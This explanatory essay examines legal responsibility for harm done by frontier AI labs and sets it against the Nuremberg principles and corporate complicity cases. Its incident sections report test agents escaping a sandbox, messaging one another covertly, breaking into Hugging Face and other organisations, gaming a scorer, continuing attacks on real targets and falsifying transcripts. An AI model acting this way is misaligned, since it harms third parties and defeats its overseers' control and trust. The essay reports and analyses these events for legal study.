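# Legal liability for AI labs and the Nuremberg principle of individual responsibility

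## The dispute over who answers for harm done by advanced AI

Who answers for harm done by advanced artificial intelligence is an open question in law and ethics. It mainly concerns frontier developers, also called AI labs, which are the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When such a model does harm, many people are usually involved: executives chose to build it, engineers trained and tested it, a contractor may have set up the test, and a customer may have typed the instruction. The model has no money and cannot be imprisoned, so responsibility falls on some of these people, on the company, or on no one.

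Courts have begun to receive lawsuits over harm done by AI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) mentions several alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Other plaintiffs want judges to halt the development of the most advanced models. Some critics go further and invoke the Nuremberg principle, which holds that a person who commits or assists an international crime is personally responsible for it, whatever their office or orders. AI developers tend to reply that AI will do far more good than harm, or that if they stopped, somebody less careful would carry on.

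### Who decides what inside a frontier developer

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose abilities come from training rather than written rules. Developers first train it to predict text. Then they give it tasks and strengthen the behaviour that scores well, a process called reinforcement learning. The model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work through a task by itself. Before release, staff run tests, called evaluations, for dangerous abilities. They do this in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should be unable to affect the outside world. They often switch off the safeguards in customers' versions to see the most the model can do.

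Titles and powers differ between companies, but the division of work is roughly similar. The board of directors hires, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive, who decides how much computing power to buy, how fast to move and when to put a product on sale. Research leads choose which models to train and on what kinds of task. Engineers build and run the training and testing systems, and some technical staff take turns on call, when they may have to judge whether an alarm justifies stopping a run. Safety researchers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and recommend precautions. Whether they can block anything depends on the company, and outsiders rarely learn much about it. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), one of the few public statements on the subject, says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. The decision therefore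 rests with a committee, and outsiders cannot tell which members argued for what.

Plaintiffs have to work out for themselves who was responsible for what. The complaint that Tech Justice Law Project (2025) published in the case of Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, alleges a different fault by each defendant: the parent body betrayed its safety mission, the operating company built and sold a defective product, a holding company profits from owning the technology, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally directed the reckless strategy" of a rushed release. These allegations show how much a case against an individual depends on knowing who decided what.

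### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented example so far comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents instead found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, got onto the internet, and looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems, all without a human directing them to.

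Between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical postmortem OpenAI published in August, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. Along the way they used a customer's account on a second service, which OpenAI does not name, and an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. The incident also affected OpenAI's own research systems, though the company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

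Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

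The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about the automatic scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete and had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI later confirmed that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others declined.

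Responsibility depends more on what OpenAI's staff knew than on what the agents did, and staff saw several warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating in this way. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal server. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of. The leaders handling the response did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

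Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July over unusual activity on its internal systems. It linked this activity to the break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says it received an alert of its own and then approached Hugging Face. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because the alert concerned OpenAI's network, and the two companies firmly established the link to Hugging Face only when they compared findings. In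 both accounts, the agents had been at large for more than a week before OpenAI understood what they had done.

The postmortem also contains admissions that could help a plaintiff. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the version of this software in use in late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though this may overstate what the version available in July could have done. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. In OpenAI's defense, it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws.

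The outside investigation cannot settle how careful OpenAI was. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which they call often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages falsified by the agents under investigation, apparently all as small trials. The evidence about those agents is therefore fairly good and partly independent, but the evidence about which people knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

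### What other tests turned up

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached had noticed anything.

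These cases differ from OpenAI's in a way that matters for blame. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with a contractor named Irregular. The models mostly reasoned as if the real targets were part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims, and writes that it is fixing things "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a decent attitude for an engineering team, but it does not settle how a court should divide damages between a lab and its contractor. Anthropic also suspended some of its training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

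OpenAI then disclosed further incidents during tests of its models by two outside bodies, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute contained the incident it found within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI reported six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and another four in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four critical, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). The California Attorney General alleges that the company admitted to losing control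 of agents over 80 times during testing.

These numbers make it difficult for any developer to call the next such event unforeseeable. Adding them up would be a mistake, because they measure different things and a lab that searches its records harder will find more events.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that OpenAI "is responsible" for the Hugging Face incident might mean that the company should pay for the damage or stop what it is doing, that somebody there deserves punishment, or only that the company acted wrongly. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

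In a civil case, one party asks a court to order another to pay money or change what it does, and usually needs to show only that its case is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes someone in order to punish them, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is civil, even though the state brings it and demands penalties, so nobody can go to prison as a result. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The Attorney General also seeks a penalty for each breach, up to a maximum that Smalley gives as $2,500. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

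The complaint also names no individual. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and a hundred "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a civil suit over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public that names Altman as well as the company. A person can therefore be a defendant without facing a criminal charge.

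Criminal punishment is harder to impose. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that what the agents did to Hugging Face would probably have broken the main US computer-crime statute if a human had done it. But most serious crimes have a mental element, meaning what a person must have intended, known or disregarded to be guilty. Someone who leaves a restaurant in another diner's coat, honestly thinking it their own, is not a thief. A piece in Just Security points out that criminal law presupposes a human agent who can bear the blame, and convicting someone of helping in another's crime requires deliberate participation.

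The responders of 27 June knew that agents were misusing an internal server, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they expected an attack on an outside company. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July apparently did not know what a colleague's team had seen in May. Together, OpenAI's staff had most of the warning signs, but perhaps no one person had enough of them to be guilty of anything. Some lawyers want new offences to fill this gap.

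Whether anyone acted wrongly does not depend on what either kind of court decides. One could think it wrong to resume testing on 7 July even if no law forbade it, and even if the agents had then stayed where they were. Whether it was wrong depends largely on what makes an act wrong. According to consequentialism, only an act's results matter, so a health service with too little vaccine should send it wherever it will save the most lives. Other people accept moral constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would produce better results. Under such a rule, a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs.

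Builders usually reply by pointing to the great benefits or to a less careful rival, and both replies are about results. Many critics dispute the forecast, but a critic can also argue that some things should not be done to people even when the predicted results are good. That objection is stronger if it holds, but it fits the surgeon, who chooses a victim and intends to kill, better than it fits OpenAI, where nobody chose Hugging Face as a victim.

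## What the Nuremberg principle says

Critics who invoke Nuremberg are borrowing a rule of criminal law that is more limited than its popular summary, that following orders is no excuse. The rule comes from three texts that lawyers wrote within five years. In the *London Agreement of 8 August 1945*, the United States, France, Britain and the Soviet Union created the International Military Tribunal. A Charter annexed to it listed the crimes the court could punish and the defences it had to refuse. The judgment followed in autumn 1946. *The Charter and Judgment of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1949), a memorandum by the UN Secretary-General, lists the results. Of the 24 men charged, one killed himself and one was too ill to stand trial. The judges sentenced twelve of the others to death and seven to prison, and acquitted three.

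In December 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed the principles behind the Charter and the judgment. A year later it asked the International Law Commission, a panel of independent jurists, to write them down. The International Law Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles*, finished in 1950, contains seven. In plain words:

- I. Whoever commits a crime under international law is responsible for it and can be punished.
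- II. It is no answer that a country's own law does not punish the act.
- III. It is no answer that the person acted as head of state or as a responsible government official.
- IV. It is no answer that a government or superior ordered the act, if the person in fact had a moral choice.
- V. Anyone charged has the right to a fair trial.
- VI. The crimes are crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity.
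- VII. Complicity in any of these crimes is also a crime.

The General Assembly never formally adopted or rejected this wording, as the international judge Antonio Cassese points out in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law recognized by the Charter*. Most lawyers now regard the principles as customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty. States can still agree on a different rule by treaty, and they have done so on the question of superior orders.

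### How a person becomes responsible

A prosecutor has to start with one of the listed crimes, none of which resembles an accident or a failure to take care. Crimes against peace are planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression, or a war that breaks a treaty. War crimes are violations of the laws of war, such as murdering prisoners, killing hostages or deporting civilians for slave labour. Crimes against humanity include murder, extermination and enslavement of civilians, and persecution on political, racial or religious grounds.

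The Charter covered crimes against humanity only when they were connected with aggressive war or war crimes, so even an atrocity could fall outside the principle. The International Military Tribunal (1946) found that the Nazi government had persecuted Jews and murdered political opponents in Germany before the war, but it declined to declare those acts crimes against humanity because the prosecution had not proved the connection. The Commission kept this requirement in 1950 and dropped it only in 1996.

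Manley Hudson, the Commission's American member, told colleagues that naval officers feared the phrase "waging a war" would make anyone who had fought in uniform a criminal. The Commission answered in its commentary that only high-ranking military personnel and high state officials can wage a war in this sense. The principle therefore does not make everyone who contributed to a war liable for aggression.

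The prosecutor must then connect a particular person to the crime. Defence lawyers at Nuremberg argued that international law applies to states and does not punish individuals, and that the state's protection extends to officials who carry out its acts. The judges rejected both arguments. "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", they wrote, and the law can be enforced only by punishing the individuals who commit them.

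A person can be liable without personally committing the crime. Under the last paragraph of article 6, leaders, organisers, instigators and accomplices who help to form or execute a common criminal plan are responsible for everything anyone does in carrying it out. The prosecution read this in a way that could cover much of a government, treating any significant part in the affairs of the Nazi Party or state as evidence of conspiracy. The Tribunal required a concrete plan to wage war, close in time to the decision and the action, and did not accept the party programme of 1920 or the boasts in *Mein Kampf* as enough. It also refused to recognise a separate crime of conspiring to commit war crimes or crimes against humanity.

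Once there was a concrete plan, though, its authorship did not matter much. "Hitler could not make aggressive war by himself", the judges wrote. He needed politicians, generals, diplomats and businessmen, and those who knowingly helped him became parties to the plan, even though a dictator had given them their tasks. (Later courts worked out what this meant for businessmen.)

Principle VII extends complicity to all three kinds of crime but does not define it. The Commission noted that article 6, taken literally, covered only accomplices in a common plan. The Tribunal had nonetheless convicted men who ordered atrocities that others committed, so the Commission concluded that the judges had in practice applied the ordinary criminal law of complicity. Cassese finds it surprising that Principle VII does not mention planning, instigating or ordering a crime, or a commander's failure to stop one.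 The principle also does not specify how much help makes someone an accomplice, or how close to the crime the help must be.

The seven principles also do not specify a mental element. The best guide is the judgment's passage on Hitler's helpers, which held that they were not innocent merely because he had made use of them, "if they knew what they were doing". Under this test of knowledge, a diplomat who hated the coming war but knew about it and helped bring it about would be guilty, while a clerk who typed railway timetables with no idea of their purpose would not. In 1950 Roberto Córdova, a Mexican member of the Commission, raised the harder case of an officer who draws up plans without knowing whether a war will ever take place. Jean Spiropoulos, the Greek jurist who had drafted the principles, replied that such details were not the Commission's business. The texts therefore leave it unclear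 whether awareness of a mere possibility is enough.

### Domestic law and high office

If a prosecutor can show all this, most of the remaining principles rule out possible defences. Under the Charter, a crime against humanity was punishable whether or not it broke the law of the country where it happened. In Principle II, the Commission extended this rule to every international crime, so a regime cannot protect its agents by legalising what they do. The Commission drew on the tribunal's judgment, which held that individuals have international duties that override their duty to obey their own state.

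Holding high office is not a defence either. Article 7 of the Charter said that it could neither excuse a defendant nor reduce the sentence. The Commission removed the part about sentencing, by eight votes to none, because it thought courts should decide that for themselves. James Brierly, the British member, remarked that holding office might just as well make a crime worse.

The line between holders of high office and subordinates is less clear. One member asked about Wilhelm Keitel, the general who had passed on many of Hitler's orders. The chairman, Georges Scelle, thought Keitel was a subordinate because he was not a ruler, and added that everyone in a totalitarian state acts under orders from the head of government. On that view, if orders were a complete defence, only Hitler could have been punished.

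### Orders and the moral choice test

Under Article 8 of the Charter, orders never free a defendant from responsibility, though they may reduce the sentence where justice requires it. The judges endorsed this article but added that the true test is not whether an order existed but "whether moral choice was in fact possible". That is hard to reconcile with Article 8. It might be a test of who deserves a lighter sentence, or of who is guilty at all.

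Suppose an officer holds a pistol to a soldier's head and tells him to shoot a prisoner. Under article 8, the soldier is guilty and can only hope for a lighter sentence. Principle IV rejects orders as a defence only "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him", so a court that found he had no such choice could acquit him. The argument over that condition spanned two days in June 1950.

The draft before the Commission followed article 8. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 46th meeting* (1950), Jesús María Yepes of Colombia attacks the draft as contrary to all legal concepts. Yepes argued that a man can be held responsible only if he is free to choose, and that a soldier who will lose his life if he disobeys is not free. Scelle raised a case then before a French military court, in which German troops had shut old men, women and children in the church at Oradour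 and set fire to it. Criminal lawyers disagreed about whether soldiers who had to obey or die could be acquitted. Córdova took the strictest view, comparing the soldier to a gangster whose chief forces him to commit a crime and holding that a man must act rightly even if he will die for it.

Brierly proposed solving this by adding the judgment's own words about moral choice to the draft. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 47th meeting* (1950) shows that the next day's debate was largely about whether this amendment reported the law of Nuremberg or changed it. Spiropoulos called it a mistake. He had found two passages in the judgment that ruled out superior orders as a defence, and Allied military courts applying the same rule had read it the same way. J. P. A. François of the Netherlands accused Brierly of camouflage, and Shuhsi Hsu of China thought the change would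 weaken the principle. Hudson replied that the judgment had softened the Charter and that the Commission could follow the judgment. The amendment passed by nine votes to three.

Spiropoulos told the meeting that he had argued elsewhere for abandoning the strict rule, but that his job here was to record what the Charter and judgment contained. He probably had the better reading of the Charter, but Brierly's rule was probably better because it is hard to justify punishing people for what they could not avoid.

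The members did not define "moral choice" and may not have agreed on what it meant. Ricardo Alfaro of Panama supported the amendment and thought choice was possible even in a totalitarian state. He gave the example of Rommel, who burned an order from Hitler to kill captured commandos. But Rommel, a celebrated commander in Africa, had more room to disobey than a private did. Brierly said later in the same meeting that a private soldier had no moral choice, though he was discussing the waging of war, not the killing of prisoners. When members specified what pressure might excuse someone, they named the threat of death. Nobody suggested that the prospect of losing a post or a promotion would be enough.

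### The rule on orders today

The *Rome Statute*, adopted in 1998, is the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a permanent court for war crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression. Article 33 keeps the general rule that orders do not relieve anyone of responsibility, whether they come from a government or from a military or civilian superior. It allows an exception only if the person had a legal duty to obey, the person did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the exception matters mainly for war crimes.

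Article 33 differs from Principle IV in its test as well as its severity. Brierly's test depends on whether the person could have refused, while article 33 depends on whether he knew, or should have seen, that he ought to refuse. A soldier who requisitions a farmer's truck, wrongly believing that the laws of war allow it, might rely on article 33. The soldier with a pistol at his head could not, because he knows that shooting the prisoner is a crime. He would have to plead duress, which the Statute covers separately in article 31.

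Lawyers still disagree about whether the exception should exist. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein held until his death that orders should be no defence at all, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, regards article 33 as the mature form of the defence. On this view, an order never justifies a crime, but it can excuse a person who obeyed because of a mistake or duress. Ceccaroni (2026) notes that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter about duress in the Erdemović case. The International Criminal Court has said little about superior orders. Its first discussion of them, in the Al Hassan case, takes up three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment, and the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* calls it a rocky start.

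### Greater-good justifications

The principles reject official position and superior orders as defenses, but they do not mention greater-good justifications. A defendant who pleads orders shifts the choice onto somebody else, while one who pleads the greater good accepts having chosen and argues that the choice was right because it prevented something worse or achieved something valuable. Nothing in Principles II to IV answers that argument.

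The Nuremberg texts' silence on a justification does not mean that they allow it. They mention one only in the definition of war crimes, which covers the devastation of towns unless military necessity justifies it. The definition makes no such exception for murder or slave labour, which suggests that the drafters did not want to allow one.

The Tribunal also considered a plea of this general kind on its merits when the defence claimed that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The judges held that preventive action on foreign soil requires an instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defence, and then checked the claim against the German navy's own records. According to an entry made two weeks before the invasion, a British landing was "not considered serious". The judges also refused to let Germany decide for itself whether the invasion was necessary. Later courts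 heard lesser-evil pleas from individual defendants, and those cases are a better guide than the principles.

### The objection that the law came after the acts

Defence lawyers at Nuremberg objected that the Allies were punishing people under a law made after the defendants acted. They argued that no state had made aggressive war a crime, no statute defined it, and no court existed to try it.

The Tribunal held that the Charter bound it regardless of the objection to retroactive punishment. It added that the rule against such punishment is a principle of justice, and that it would be unjust to spare men who attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties they knew about. Finally, it argued that aggressive war was already criminal. Germany and the other parties to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which bound 63 nations by 1939, had renounced war as an instrument of policy. The Pact prescribed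 no punishment, but neither did the Hague Convention of 1907 on the conduct of war, and military courts had for years punished individuals who violated that convention's rules.

The comparison with the Hague Convention is clever but only partly convincing. Courts had punished soldiers for abusing prisoners, but the Tribunal could not name one that had punished anyone for starting a war. The nearest precedent it offered was the Treaty of Versailles's plan to try the former German Emperor, who was never tried. It also relied on a 1924 protocol that never came into force.

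Cassese concedes that some of the principles seem to have been new, but thinks the General Assembly's resolution later did much to make them law. Klokeid (2024), in *The Enduring and Controversial Legacy of the Nuremberg Trials*, accepts that it is reasonable to object to trials for ill-defined crimes, but adds that the perpetrators of the Holocaust had crossed any line that might be drawn. This answers the objection well for mass murder but poorly for aggression, which neither the Charter nor the judgment defined.

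The objection is much weaker for the crimes on the list, since nobody can now claim to be surprised that they are crimes. But it applies in full to extending the list to a new kind of conduct, such as building a dangerous technology.

### The objection that only the losers stood trial

All four judges came from the victorious powers, and article 3 of the Charter barred the defendants from challenging them. The court had jurisdiction only over people who had acted for the European Axis. Klokeid recounts that a Soviet judge tried to add the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn to the list of German crimes, although Soviet forces had committed it.

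One complaint is that guilty people on the winning side escaped. That is unjust, but it does not make the defendants any less guilty, just as a burglar cannot demand an acquittal because the police let another burglar go. The other complaint is that biased judges may convict the wrong people. Katyn shows that this danger was real, though the final judgment does not mention the massacre.

The Tribunal replied briefly that the four powers had done together what any of them could have done alone, and that the defendants were entitled only to a fair trial on the facts and the law. There is some evidence that they got one. The defence called 61 witnesses, 19 defendants testified, and three were acquitted. Klokeid points out that the likely alternatives were worse, because Churchill had favoured summary executions and Stalin wanted trials with the verdicts settled in advance.

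The Commission tried to make the rule general by applying Principle I to any person, whereas article 6 had applied only to those who served the Axis. But enforcing a general rule requires a court that can take custody of the accused. Some members warned in 1950 that the trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo had worked only because the victors occupied both countries and already held the defendants, and that aggressors would face punishment only if they lost. The Commission nevertheless voted eight to one, with two abstentions, that a permanent international court was desirable. States took another 48 years to agree on its statute.

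## When a supplier, manager or technician shares in a crime

The Nuremberg texts made complicity a crime without defining it, so later courts had to decide who inside a firm counts as an accomplice. They have mostly looked at what a person contributed to the crime, what they knew or intended, and what power they had to prevent it. People who work in the same office can be judged very differently. The clearest example is from March 1946, when a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a pest-control firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz.

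### An owner, a manager and a technician

The firm, Tesch and Stabenow, sold Zyklon B, a form of prussic acid that kills lice and other vermin. The manufacturer sent the gas straight to the customers, while Tesch and Stabenow took the orders and provided equipment, technicians and training. Army barracks and SS concentration camps bought the gas. The camps had an ordinary use for it, but the SS also murdered people with it. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, the three men were charged with supplying gas for killing Allied nationals "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

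Bruno Tesch owned the firm. Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, had the same legal authority to act for it as Tesch, and ran it while Tesch travelled, which was up to 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician. He fumigated ships and checked delousing chambers, including some in concentration camps.

Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a product with legitimate uses is not a war crime, even if the supplier knows something about the other use. The prosecutor answered that anyone who supplies the means of murder, knowing what they are for, is an accessory to the murder. The judge advocate, who summed up the case, thought the law was clear and told the court it had to be sure of three facts: the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, this firm had supplied the gas, and the accused knew what it was for.

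The defence suggested that the gas might have come from another supplier. That was hard to believe, because Tesch had stated under oath, in a document in The National Archives, that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. The main question at trial was therefore whether the defendants knew how the gas was being used.

The most damaging witness was Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper. He testified that in autumn 1942 he had found in the files a report of a meeting between Tesch and army leaders. According to the report, the army leaders had told Tesch that burying growing numbers of Jews after shooting them was unhygienic, and that they proposed to kill them with prussic acid instead. Tesch had suggested releasing the gas in a closed room, as was done with vermin, and had offered to train SS men. Sehm said he made a note of this, took it home and burned it the next day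 on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered a report that the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Another recalled that Tesch, apparently in shock, had told her people were being gassed.

Tesch denied all of it, and the evidence had weaknesses. The stenographer who remembered a report had seen nothing in it about a meeting with army leaders. Sehm's friend and the friend's wife supported his story, but they had discussed it between their testimonies. Even the prosecutor admitted that Tesch had little direct information about what the SS did with the gas. The judge advocate thought the prosecution's real strength was the general inference that a man like Tesch must have known every little thing about his business, and Auschwitz was his second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943. The defence had a good answer about the quantities, which was that killing people takes much less gas than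 killing insects, so the murders would hardly have shown up in the order book.

The case against Weinbacher was even weaker. No witness had told him about the killings or seen him read the report. The prosecution relied on his position, because he was in charge for more than half the year and had access to the books and the travel reports. The judge advocate asked whether a man who earned a commission on profits would have kept watching the figures for a less profitable part of the business. His lawyer objected that he was only an employee, like Sehm and the stenographer, whom nobody had prosecuted although they said they had known about the killings. But unlike a bookkeeper, Weinbacher could have refused an order for gas.

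Drosihn testified that he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity, and that he had told Tesch so. The judge advocate asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, knowing how the gas was used could not make him guilty.

The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and both were hanged. The report gives no reasons for the verdicts, so the court may simply have doubted that Drosihn knew. But the summing-up shows what the court had been told about power, and the principle is sensible. Someone with no say over deliveries does not contribute to them by failing to stop them. A technician can still contribute in other ways. If Drosihn had taught SS men how to gas prisoners, which he denied, he would have contributed directly, whether or not he could cancel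 an order.

Weinbacher's conviction is the most troubling of the three verdicts. The court hanged him on the inference that a manager knows what is in the files. That inference is reasonable, but according to the defence, many of the reports went unread.

### IG Farben and Krupp

American judges were more cautious in a case involving the same gas. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Carl Krauch and 22 other men from the chemical company IG Farben between August 1947 and July 1948, as recorded in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). Farben part-owned Degesch, the company that controlled the sale of Zyklon B, and some of the defendants sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The tribunal accepted that the SS had used the gas for mass murder, but it acquitted these men because neither the volume of sales nor the deliveries to concentration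 camps proved that they knew about the killings. The prosecutors had no evidence like the report that Sehm described.

The tribunal did convict several of Farben's managers over slave labour, above all at the synthetic rubber and fuel plant that the company built beside Auschwitz with prisoners from the camp. They had helped to plan or run the plant, or to find workers for it. Merely sitting on Farben's board was not enough. Another tribunal convicted Alfried Krupp, who owned the steel and arms company of that name, and most of the managers tried with him. They had plundered factories in occupied countries and used forced labour, and the judges gave weight to evidence that the firm had itself asked for prisoners. (Many of these men pleaded that the government had left them no choice.)

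Neither tribunal convicted anyone of planning or waging aggressive war, although both companies had helped to rearm Germany. Supplying a state that later attacks its neighbours is therefore not enough to make a businessman guilty of the attack. The convictions were for plunder and forced labour by the defendants' own companies, and the defendants could hardly claim not to have known about these crimes.

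### Knowledge or purpose

In all these cases the prosecution tried to show that a defendant knew about a crime and helped anyway. Courts still disagree about whether that is enough. Under the knowledge test, a person is guilty of aiding a crime if they deliberately do something that they know helps someone commit it. Under the purpose test, they must also act in order to help the crime happen.

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) traces the knowledge test to customary law and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that it is enough for the helper to be aware of the crime's essential elements. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, but it can be given from far away and long beforehand. The purpose test comes from article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which covers someone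 who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime.

The two tests would probably treat Tesch and Weinbacher differently. If Sehm's account was true, Tesch proposed a method of killing and offered to teach it, which looks like purpose. Weinbacher may have processed the orders only because it was his job and he earned a commission. If he knew about the killing, he would be guilty under the knowledge test, but a court that applied the purpose test could acquit him. Most suppliers are more like Weinbacher, because they want the customer's money and do not care much what happens next.

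Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, if they either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier that maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client means to use it for crimes. The supplier could be guilty even if it didn't want the crimes to happen.

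The leading case on this rule concerned Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro. The ICC (2014) convicted him, by a majority, as an accessory to murder, attacks on civilians, pillage and the destruction of property. The judges required him to have contributed significantly to each crime, not just to the group's activities in general. He also had to know that the group intended to commit each specific crime, meaning that its members wanted the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. He did not have to be near the crimes or share the attackers' intention. The judges acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery because those crimes had not been part of the group's common purpose.

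### Cisco's sales to China

Some alleged victims have sued suppliers for damages in civil court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement sued Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, and its executives for aiding and abetting violations of international law. They alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed China to identify and arrest them.

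They lost on 23 June 2026. Their main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that human-rights advocates have long tried to use against multinational companies. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in the majority opinion that the court would "close the door" that a 2004 decision had left open, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports. Eight justices also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports both votes.

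The ruling decided that these two laws give victims no way to sue over such help, but it did not clear Cisco of giving it. It also left international criminal law unchanged, so a person who helps a foreign state commit a crime against humanity can still be guilty. A prosecutor has to bring that case, though, and few have tried to bring one against a technology supplier. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had severely curbed, if not extinguished, lawsuits over American complicity in crimes such as torture and genocide, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Lawyers who advise companies read the ruling in much the same way. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, by Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues, describes a significant litigation risk that has now largely gone.

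Therefore, if an AI developer's government customer harms foreigners, the victims now have much less chance of winning damages from the developer in an American federal court. They might still sue the developer under ordinary state or foreign law.

### Developers of AI used in war

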